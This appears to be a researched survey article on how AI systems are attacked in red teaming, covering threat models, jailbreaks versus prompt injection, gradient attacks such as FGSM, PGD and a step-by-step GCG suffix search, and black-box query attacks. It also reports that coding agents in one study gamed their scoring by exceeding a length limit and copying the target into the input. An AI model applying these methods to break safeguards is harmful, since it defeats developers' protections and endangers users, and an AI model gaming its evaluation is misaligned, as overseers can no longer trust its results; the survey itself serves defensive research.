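# How AI systems are attacked in red teaming: gradient attacks, black-box queries, prompt injection, poisoning, extraction and multi-turn escalation

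## What a red team attacks, with what access and to what end

Red teaming is attacking a system, with its owner's consent or for research, to find its failures before anyone else does. *Artificial intelligence red-teaming*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the practice for AI as structured testing that looks for flaws in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The model or system under attack is called the target.

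Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. In Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. In an early example from computer security, the US Air Force published the results in 1974 of an authorised attack on Multics, then the most secure operating system in the industry. As Karger and Schell (2002) recall in *Thirty Years Later*, the attackers planted a trap door in a development machine at MIT and confirmed that the manufacturer, Honeywell, passed it on to a computer in the Pentagon. Nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, although the report hinted at it. Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974), in *Security Test and Evaluation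 Tools*, described a field that still relied mainly on people reading source code by hand. By the time the Defense Science Board published *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), standard red-team work included both attacks on computer systems and mock opposing forces. The term later spread from these fields to AI, and it reached a wide public in August 2023, when thousands of people at the DEF CON hacker conference signed up to attack eight language models.

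That event encouraged a narrow view of red teaming as a person typing at a chatbot until it misbehaves. CSET, at Georgetown University, objected in *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* that this view leaves out every system that is not a language model, as well as theft of the model and tampering with its training data. Majumdar and colleagues go further and want red teams to ask whether a problem needs AI at all, long before there is a model to prompt. Practice has broadened to some extent. OWASP, a software-security foundation, covers applications and agents as well as models in its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which sets out eight phases from planning to repair.

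### What there is to attack

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable constants, called weights. Given an input *x*, such as the pixel values of a photograph, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each answer it can give. A standard formula turns these logits, *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, into probabilities: *p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). If an image classifier with only two classes gives a photograph a logit of 3 for "stop sign" and 1 for "speed limit", the probabilities are about 88% and 12%. An attacker can change the answer to "speed limit" by raising its logit relative to the other by slightly more than 2.

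Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss function *L*, which measures how wrong the model's output is on an example with a known right answer *y*. For a classifier the usual choice is −log *p*ᵧ, which is near zero when the right answer gets a high probability and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The gradient of the loss lists one slope per weight, each giving how fast *L* would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step against its slope, θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ), where θ is all the weights and η is the step size, and repeats this over the training data. The weights normally stay fixed once the model is in use. An attacker who has them can also compute the gradient of *L* with respect to the input *x*, and use it to find which small changes to *x* would increase the loss most.

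Language models work on tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words. Given a sequence, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Because tokens are discrete, an attacker can't change one slightly, as they could the brightness of a pixel, and has to substitute a different token. A gradient computed on text is therefore only a rough guide to which substitution will help.

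Developers first pre-train these models on a vast scrape of internet text, then fine-tune them on human-written examples and human ratings, which teaches them to refuse some requests. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's taxonomy of attacks, that fine-tuning curbs capabilities the model gained in pre-training, which an attacker can then try to recover.

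The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and any web page or email that the software fetches all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs a user's text as if it were a command. An attack can do more harm when the target is an agent, a program that repeatedly prompts a model, carries out the tool calls the model writes and feeds the results back to it.

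### Goals, timing, powers and view

A claim that a system resists attack means little until someone specifies the attack. This specification, called a threat model, covers what the attacker wants, when they act, what they can change and what they can see.

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers' goals by the property the attack violates. An integrity violation makes the system misbehave in a way the attacker chooses, such as when a car's software classifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign. An availability breakdown denies other people the service, for instance by making the model do a long, pointless task before each answer. A privacy compromise discloses information such as training data, a hidden prompt, a user's files or the model's weights. All three have close counterparts in ordinary computer security. For generative models, the taxonomy adds a different kind of failure called misuse,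 in which the system does exactly what its user asks and the attack defeats the owner's restrictions on that use.

An attacker can act while the model is in training or once it is in use. During training, the attacker may control some of the data, the code or the weights. Once the model is in use, the attacker may only be able to send queries, or may have what Vassilev and colleagues call resource control, the ability to write to a document or web page that the model will later read. An insertion point is a place where the attacker can write, such as an email body. Some attacks require access at both stages. For a backdoor, the attacker plants training examples that contain a trigger, then presents the trigger once the model is in use.

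NIST is revising this scheme. The draft, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), keeps stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge as its dimensions. NIST (2026) announced that the draft focuses on agents and includes a new index of attacks on them. Comments are open until 18 December 2026.

What the attacker can see decides which methods are available at all. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access:

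- **Full internals.** A white-box attacker knows the architecture and the weights, can watch internal states, and can compute the gradient of any internal or output value. One backward pass through the model gives the slope for every input number at once.
- **Outputs with scores.** A black-box attacker at this level sends inputs and gets back the logits or probabilities for all classes or tokens. There is no gradient, but the attacker can tell whether a change helped, because the score of the wanted answer moves even when the answer itself stays the same.
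- **Outputs alone.** The attacker sees only the final label or text. With a classifier, a near miss and a hopeless attempt look identical. With a chatbot the attacker can at least read the refusal, and needs a judge (a program, a model or a person) to decide how close it came.

Real services fall between these levels. Some return probabilities for their output, and some let the user bias particular tokens. Vassilev and colleagues define the levels slightly differently. Their white-box attacker also knows the training data, and they call the cases in between "gray-box", such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. An attacker without the weights can still use gradient methods by computing gradients on a surrogate, a stand-in model under their own control, and trying the result on the target.

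Security researchers assume that an attacker also knows the defence. The convention goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system apart from the key. Nasr and colleagues apply it to language models and assume that the attacker also has ample computing power. They do not count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Using adaptive attacks, which are redesigned around a particular defence, they got past all 12 of the published defences they tried.

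Vassilev and colleagues call full knowledge a very strong assumption, useful for testing the worst case, and regard black-box attacks as the most practical. Majumdar and colleagues add that attacks in the wild are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. A successful white-box attack therefore proves that a defence can fail, but shows much less about how often it will fail against real attackers. A failed attack is even weaker evidence, since a better attacker may not have tried yet. The organisers of a test can also decide how much access the red team gets. The Defense Science Board made this point about a Navy programme that looked for weaknesses in missile submarines, where the red team could not have done its work without details of the boats.

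### Who is attacking whom

Jailbreaks and prompt injections have different victims, although people often use the terms interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party usually plants text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text instead of its rightful instructions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise their inbox, and one email contains an instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. If the assistant complies, the user is harmed despite having done nothing wrong.

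Jailbreaks and injections therefore cause different harms. Nasr and colleagues observe that work on jailbreaks mostly concerns content that is dangerous to the public, while injections target particular users, through stolen data, deleted files or emails they never meant to send. Countermeasures also differ, because a company can ban an account used for repeated jailbreak attempts, but the account involved in an injection belongs to the victim.

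The terminology is not settled. Vassilev and colleagues use "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user's own text overrides the application's system prompt, and "indirect" for planted text. They group the two because both exploit the same mixing of instructions and data, and planted text can use the same tricks of wording as a jailbreak. But the shared name covers both a user attacking a company and a stranger attacking a user, which a threat model has to distinguish.

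### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks on language models as a loop with four steps. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores each by running it on the target, selects the most promising, and updates how they generate the next batch. Formally, the attacker looks for an input *x* that maximises a score *S*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* is the target and *S* measures how close its output is to the attacker's goal.

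The methods differ mainly in how they carry out the steps. A gradient attack uses gradients to propose token substitutions. A genetic search keeps a population of prompts and mutates the best of them, often with a second language model writing the mutations. In reinforcement learning, the update step changes the weights of an attacker model, a language model that writes the attacks and earns a reward when one works. A human red teamer reads the reply, guesses what went wrong and rewords the request. Access to gradients improves the proposals, and access to logits makes the scores finer. The loop can also require many queries. By Nasr and colleagues' count, GCG, a widely used gradient attack, runs 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 in all, to tune a suffix of only 20 tokens.

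Poisoning fits this loop badly because the attacker has to plant the data before the target model is trained, and so can't score candidates on it. Scoring a candidate properly would require training a model, so poisoners test on surrogate models and then, in many cases, get only one attempt at the target. Planting a document in a store that a system searches at the time of use fits the loop better, since an attacker with query access can see the effect at once.

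In data extraction, the attacker does not know the right answer in advance. A model that prints a plausible telephone number may have memorised it or made it up, and Vassilev and colleagues note that models sometimes attach real details to the wrong person. A typical extraction attack collects many outputs, rather than searching for one best prompt, and then runs a statistical test to identify which of them were in the training data. Stealing a model's weights can involve even less trial and error. In some versions, the attacker treats each query and its answer as an equation and solves for the unknowns.

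The table lists six families of attack, which overlap because they are named for different things. Gradient and black-box attacks are named for the attacker's access, prompt injection for the route in, poisoning for the tampering with data, extraction for the goal, and multi-turn escalation for how the conversation develops. For example, an attack that used gradients to tune the wording of a prompt injection would belong in two rows.

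| Family | Access the attacker needs | When they act | Usual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks | White-box access to the target or to a surrogate | Use | Wrong behaviour, misuse |
| Black-box queries | Outputs, with or without scores | Use | Wrong behaviour, misuse |
| Multi-turn escalation | Outputs alone, across a conversation | Use | Misuse |
| Prompt injection | An insertion point; queries help but are not essential | Use | Wrong behaviour, disclosure, loss of service |
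| Poisoning | Ability to plant data that the system will learn from or retrieve | Training, or before retrieval | Wrong behaviour, loss of service, misuse through a backdoor |
| Extraction | Outputs; scores make it easier | Use | Disclosure |

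## Gradient attacks on models whose internals are known

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. An attacker with white-box access can calculate which alteration to make. The simplest case is a linear image classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "stop sign" if the total is above zero and "speed limit" if it is below.

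Suppose the image has 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker may change each pixel by at most *e* = 0.01. They brighten the pixels with positive weights and darken those with negative weights, so every change raises the score. The total increase is *e* × Σ|*w*| = 0.01 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 1.0. If they brightened or darkened each pixel at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by only 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01. The image would look about equally noisy either way, but the aligned changes have a hundred times the effect. They raise a score of −0.5, or 62% confidence in "speed limit", to +0.5, or 62% confidence in "stop sign".

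Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. The limit on how much each pixel can change stays the same however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels. They tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Changing each pixel by 0.25, which is visible but leaves the digits legible, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

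### From one step to many

Deep networks are not linear. But Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build them from nearly linear parts, because those are easier to train, and that a linear approximation should therefore be good enough to attack them. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the weights. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

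The attacker runs the network forward to get the loss *L* for the right answer *y*, then backward to get the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. They keep only the sign of each slope and move every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. To steer the network towards a particular wrong class, they compute the loss for that class instead and move the pixels to lower it. With ε = 0.25, one neural network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time, on a photograph with ε = 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record.

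The linear explanation has been disputed. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and bend where two regions meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the network bends more often along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. But *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) had found that the logit of the wrong class rises almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Both can be true, since the logit can rise steadily along a path with many small bends. The linear explanation seems to hold only as an approximation.

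Because of the bends, a slope measured at the original image becomes less reliable as the attacker moves away from it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and measuring again after each:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ*L*(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)))

The attacker starts at the original image or at a random point within ε of it, and takes a step of size α, smaller than ε. The projection Π then moves any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The attacker repeats this until the loss stops rising, and can start again from another random point in case the search got stuck. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The searches ended at many different points, but their final losses clustered tightly,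 with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

### Training against the attack

If PGD does find nearly the worst case, a developer can train on it. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in *S* of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

*S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as those that alter no pixel by more than ε, and E is the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the change that most increases the given network's loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the network learns from the attacked images. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of images against the current weights, updates the weights using the attacked images, and attacks the new weights in the next round.

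Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training, for the reason shown in the linear example. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network with FGSM examples, which cut its error rate on such examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% to 90%. Their test was lenient, though, because it used the same one-step attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues' networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits against the strongest attacks the researchers tried, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. This robustness also required much larger networks than ordinary accuracy does.

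The difficulties seen in these 2017 results persisted. Zou, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) that people who build vision systems almost never use such defences. The training takes a lot of computation, accuracy on ordinary images drops, and the protection usually covers only a narrowly defined attack. For example, a network that withstands small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few.

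### When the gradient is useless

A network can also withstand a gradient attack because the attacker's gradient has stopped working, while the adversarial examples are still there. Researchers call this gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner exposed an early case with an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class *t*:

minimise ‖δ‖² + *c* · *f*(*x* + δ), where *f*(*x*′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ *Z*(*x*′)ᵢ − *Z*(*x*′)ₜ , −κ )

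The first term is the squared size of the change. In the second, *Z* stands for the logits, and *f* compares the highest logit among the other classes with the logit of *t*. It reaches zero when the two are equal, and the attacker can set κ above zero to require a more confident mistake. The constant *c* sets the weight given to success relative to the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to look for the smallest *c* that still gave a successful attack. To keep every pixel between 0 and 1, they wrote the altered image as ½(tanh(*w*) + 1), which always stays in that range, and ran gradient descent on *w*. They then rounded each pixel to a whole brightness level.

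Carlini and Wagner studied defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network with its logits divided by a "temperature" *T*, often 100, and removes the division when the network is in use. During training, the network compensates by making its logits about 100 times larger. Once the division is removed, these larger logits give probabilities so close to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest that ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. The success rate of an older attack, which worked on the probabilities, fell from 91% at *T* = 1 to 0.5% at *T* = 100. Carlini and Wagner's attack worked on the logits and succeeded every time. The size of the change it needed to make to the input was unrelated to the temperature.

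In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as secure against white-box attacks, but seven relied on broken gradients. The researchers found three causes of broken gradients and a way round each.

Some defences first clean the image with a step that has no usable gradient, such as a denoiser. Since the cleaned image closely resembles the original, the attacker can run the step normally but calculate the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many iterations. Other defences transform the input at random, which makes any single gradient misleading, so the attacker averages gradients over many random draws. A third group passes the input through a long loop of computation,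 in which gradients shrink towards zero or become extremely large. The attacker avoids differentiating through the loop by searching only among images that it would leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues used these methods to break six of the seven defences completely, cutting accuracy to between 0% and 9% when they left out any adversarial training that the designers had added. The seventh kept 55% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on broken gradients, kept 47%, about what its designers had reported.

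The paper also lists checks that a tester can run. A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one, and an attack without gradients should not beat one that uses them. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient search misses. Allowing larger changes should raise the success rate, and allowing unlimited changes should take it to 100%, because the attacker can then replace the image. If any check fails, the low success rate probably reflects a bad attack.

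### Why text is harder

To attack a language model with gradients, the attacker needs a loss that measures progress. The usual choice is the probability of a compliant opening, a phrase such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. If *x* is the whole prompt and *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the tokens of the opening, the loss is

*L*(*x*) = −Σᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *x*, *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

Zou and colleagues chose to target the start of a compliant answer because a request has many possible complete answers, and the attacker would have to pick one in advance. They found that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue.

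The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and a small step along the gradient of this loss almost never lands on the embedding of another token. An attacker who runs the model on their own machine can skip the tokens and alter the embeddings directly, and FGSM and PGD then work as they do on images. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, tested this on requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, one step succeeded for 12.6% of the requests and ten steps for 35.6%. They then replaced the backward pass with a linear prediction of the gradient from the model's internal state, which takes less compute. One-step success fell to 6.8%, but each attempt took so much less time that successes per second rose more than sixfold. Users can't enter altered embeddings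 in a chat window, so these results are better evidence of how fragile a model is than of what its users could do to it.

Models that accept images give attackers a continuous input, which text does not. Pixels reach the language model through a chain of differentiable computations, so an attacker with the weights can run PGD on the image to raise the probability of the chosen opening of the reply. Rounding the pixels afterwards weakens the attack little. A 299-by-299 colour image also has 268,203 adjustable numbers, whereas a typical text-only attack has 20 tokens. Zou and colleagues note that earlier attacks on image-accepting models often had to specify only the first token of the reply. Targeting only that token is risky in a text-only attack, because the search may find words that make the model drop the request and do something else.

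### One iteration of GCG

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient only to draw up a shortlist, then tests the candidates on it by running the model. The attacker leaves the request as it is and appends a suffix of 20 arbitrary tokens. The mathematical trick is to write the token at each position as a long list with a 1 for the current token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Treating those entries as continuous gives each possible token a slope. With the usual settings, one iteration goes like this:

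1. Run the model forward and backward once on the current prompt. For each of the 20 positions, this gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary of how the loss would change if that token stood there. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that makes 640,000 estimates.
2. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens whose estimates promise the largest fall in the loss.
3. Make 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick one position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
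4. Run all 512 candidates through the model and compute their actual losses.
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest loss and begin the next iteration from it.

The fourth step is necessary because the estimates are crude. *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that they come from a straight-line approximation around the current token, and swapping a token is a large jump. Testing all 640,000 swaps would avoid the approximation but take 1,250 times as many evaluations. Even with the shortlist, a full run takes 256,000 evaluations, by Nasr and colleagues' count.

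Small choices in the search greatly affect the success rate. AutoPrompt, an older method, is nearly identical to GCG but picks one position before each round and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues tested whether each method could make Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, print exact harmful strings. With the same number of candidates per round, AutoPrompt succeeded on 3% of the strings and GCG on 57%.

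An attack on a harmful request counted as a success if the model made any attempt to comply. Suffixes tuned separately for each request worked on 99% of requests with Vicuna-7B, another open model, and on 56% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Zou and colleagues also tuned a single suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones, where it worked on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. Surprisingly, the shared suffix beat the individually tuned ones on Llama 2, probably because many of the individual searches got stuck. If so, the 56% understated how vulnerable the model was. All these rates are for small models from 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

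### An opening is not an answer

GCG's loss covers only the opening phrase of a reply, and early tests often failed to check the content of the rest. Like Zou and colleagues, *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", so a rambling or useless reply would pass. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), GCG's success rate on one very small model was 93.3% under a similar rule based on how replies began, but 62.6% when GPT-4o judged their content.

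Xu and colleagues describe two ways a forced opening can fail. The model may produce the phrase and then refuse in the next sentence, or it may appear to comply while doing something harmless, such as writing a function with an alarming name but innocuous code. Their attack changes the loss to address both. Until the opening appears, the loss also penalises refusals that the researchers collected from the model beforehand. Once it appears, the loss penalises whatever continuation the model is currently producing, which pushes the search towards a different one. An attacker can't target the right continuation directly because they don't know the answer they are trying to get.

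With this loss and a better shortlist, they reached 100% on three open models from 2023, where GCG reached 98%, 54% and 92%. But an earlier variant, I-GCG, also reached 100% on all three, so these models are now too easy to show which of the newer attacks is better.

### Improving the search

In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept GCG's loss but divided the computing budget differently. They replaced one search of 500 steps with ten searches of 30 steps, then continued the four most promising for 50 steps each, for the same total. When choosing which to continue, they gave extra weight to the requests that a suffix was still failing on, because in a plain average, success on easy requests can hide failure on hard ones. The success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

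Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, questioned whether the tuned tokens belong at the end of the prompt. On Qwen2.5-7B, tokens tuned to go before the request succeeded 60% of the time, against 45% for a suffix. On Vicuna, tokens tuned as a prefix succeeded 83% of the time in that position, and 99% if the attacker could also try them at the end. Some of that gain must come from having two attempts. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (2026) tested Soft-GCG, which treats each position as an adjustable blend of tokens during the search. Soft-GCG matched GCG's success at about 33 times the speed.

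In the same paper, attack success fell as models grew and was negligible on a model with 12 billion parameters. *The Resurgence of GCG* reports a similar decline. Larger models may be more robust, or the search may just work less well on them. Experience with image classifiers suggests trying hard to improve the attack before concluding that larger models are more robust.

*Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to automate that effort. The researchers gave a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, the code of 33 existing attack methods, their results, and a script that scored any new method under a fixed limit on computation. The agent studied the results, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it and used the outcome to plan the next one, largely without human help. It produced a better program for finding attack text but never wrote such text itself, unlike the attacker models in later sections.

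For practice, the agent had to make models output ten random tokens in response to a 15-token input. Random targets have no meaning to exploit, so a low loss has to come from good searching. The agent ran 100 experiments on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. For comparison, the researchers tuned the settings of the 25 best existing methods with Optuna, a standard optimisation tool, for 100 trials each. On new targets for one of the practice models, the agent's best method reached an average loss of 0.26, against 2.45 for the best tuned existing method.

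The researchers then turned to Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist prompt injection. The attack had to make the model print one fixed word instead of answering a user's harmless request. The agent had never worked on this model or task, but its best method succeeded on all 50 requests, compared with 82% for the best older method after tuning. Methods from two other agents, Kimi K2.6 and one based on GPT-5.5, reached 100% and 92%. In a separate experiment, agent-written methods clearly beat existing ones against an open safeguard model, which screens messages for other models.

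A good enough search succeeded against a model with 70 billion parameters and special training, which is evidence against treating GCG's failures on larger models as robustness. But making a model print one fixed word is much easier than getting a detailed answer to a harmful request, and the result doesn't show that the same methods would produce such an answer.

Most of the agents' gains came from recombining parts of published attacks and tuning the settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to get past stalled progress, such as replacing some tokens at random. Access to the library of published attacks made a large difference. Claude's best practice loss was 0.12 when it could draw on all 33 methods and 2.12 when it started with GCG alone. The agents also cheated at times. When honest improvements ran out in one run, Claude lengthened the suffix beyond the limit and searched for lucky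 random seeds, which improved its practice score but did not help on new targets. The GPT-5.5 agent noticed that the input was longer than the target and put the target into the input.

The paper proposes that every new defence should survive this kind of automated attack before anyone believes it. That is a reasonable minimum, because so much of the improvement came from ideas that were already public. This test applies directly only to models whose weights the tester has, and suffixes tuned on one model often fail on unrelated ones. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), injections that succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

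## Black-box attacks that learn from queries

An attacker without the target's weights can still learn from its outputs. With an image classifier, they can train a surrogate model on the target's answers and attack the surrogate. If the target returns scores, they can measure which changes to an image move the scores towards a wrong answer. If it returns only labels, they can start from an image the target already gets wrong and gradually make it more like the one they want to disguise, while keeping it misclassified.

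### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

An adversarial example made for one model often fools another model trained for the same task, which researchers call transfer. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that an attacker can exploit this with neither the target's weights nor its training data. They had MetaMind, an online service, train a classifier on handwritten digits, after which they could only submit images and read the labels. To build a surrogate, they wrote 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, ten of each, and repeated three steps:

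1. Ask the target to label every new image in the set.
2. Train the surrogate on the labelled images.
3. Make a new image from each existing one and add it to the set.

The new image is *x*′ = *x* + λ · sign(∇ₓ*F*ᵧ(*x*)), where *F*ᵧ is the surrogate's score for *y*, the label the target gave *x*, and λ is a small step size, here 0.1. The surrogate's output changes fastest in this direction, so the target's label for the new image is likely to help locate the target's decision boundaries. The training set doubles each round and reaches 6,400 images after six rounds. Surrogates trained on random noise learned nothing useful.

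Papernot and colleagues then ran FGSM on the surrogate with ε = 0.3, which leaves the digits legible. The target misclassified 78.72% of the results, although the surrogate could read only 67% of ordinary digits. Starting from 150 standard test digits instead gave 84.24%. The surrogate can therefore be a poor copy, as long as its boundaries run roughly where the target's do. (An attacker who wants to steal the model needs a much better one.)

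*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) cut the number of queries by extending only a random sample of the images in later rounds. It reports misclassification rates of 96.19% on a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google, using 800 queries for each. Masking the target's gradients does little to stop this attack, because the attacker uses the surrogate's gradients instead. Once the surrogate is ready, the attacker can attack any number of further images without querying the target again.

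These tasks were simple, though, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) noted in *ZOO* that the method hardly scaled to ImageNet, a collection of large photographs in 1,000 classes. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* that transfer is also less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. Two models may both stop classifying an altered image as a stop sign but give it different wrong labels.

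### Estimating a gradient from scores

When the target returns scores, the attacker can measure its slopes directly. They raise one input number slightly, lower it by the same amount, and compare the two scores:

∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ ≈ ( *f*(*x* + *h*·*e*ᵢ) − *f*(*x* − *h*·*e*ᵢ) ) / 2*h*

Here *h* is a tiny step and *e*ᵢ picks out the *i*-th number. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so one gradient takes 301,056 queries, while an attacker with the weights needs only a single backward pass. Clarifai, an image-recognition company, charged at least $2.40 per thousand queries in 2018, so one gradient would have cost over $700, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients.

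Chen and colleagues' attack, ZOO, estimates slopes for 128 of the numbers, updates those, and picks another 128, rather than measuring the whole gradient before each move. It also searches for a small noise pattern, such as 32 by 32 pixels, and enlarges it to fit the image, which leaves 3,072 numbers to adjust instead of 150,528. If progress stalls, the attack switches to a finer pattern and concentrates on the regions that have changed most so far, which tend to lie near the main object.

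Ilyas and colleagues used natural evolution strategies (NES), which change every pixel at once. The attacker draws *n* patterns of random noise, *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, adds and subtracts each one, and estimates the gradient as

*g* = (1 / 2*n*σ) Σᵢ [ *P*(*x* + σ*u*ᵢ) − *P*(*x* − σ*u*ᵢ) ] *u*ᵢ

*P* is the probability of the class the attacker wants, and σ sets the strength of the noise. The sum adds patterns that raise *P* and subtracts patterns that lower it, so it points roughly in the direction that increases *P*. The estimate is crude, but PGD uses only the sign of each slope and can tolerate many errors. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, the attack produced a chosen wrong class for 99.2% of images with ε = 0.05. The whole attack took a median of 11,550 queries, while measuring a single gradient one pixel value at a time would have taken 536,406.

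*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) does not use a gradient. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting the pixel values up or down by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts its colours to one limit or the other, and queries the target. If the gap between the right answer's score and the next-highest score shrinks, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another square. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

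The shape matters because most image classifiers of the time began by sliding small square filters over the picture, and a solid square fills more of those filters than the same number of scattered pixels. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, squares needed 73 queries on average, against 401 for scattered pixels with independent signs. Squares averaged 197 queries on a second network and 31 on a third. The median on the third was one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half the images. Any wrong answer counted as success in these attacks, which is much easier than obtaining a chosen one, so the figures aren't comparable with those for NES.

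A search without gradients can also expose gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked the digit classifiers that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand small changes to every pixel, but their attacks limited the total size of the change instead. At one setting, accuracy was 69.2% under PGD from a single starting point, 36% under PGD from 100 starting points, and 2.4% under the Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

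### Walking along the boundary with labels alone

If the target returns only a label, small changes to an image usually don't change the output. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), therefore starts with an image that the target already labels differently from the original. This can be random noise or a picture of the class the attacker wants. The attack takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image constant. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original and checks again. If either step restores the right label, the attack returns to the previous image. It adjusts its step size so that about half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, a sign that the boundary between the right and wrong labels is nearly flat at that scale.

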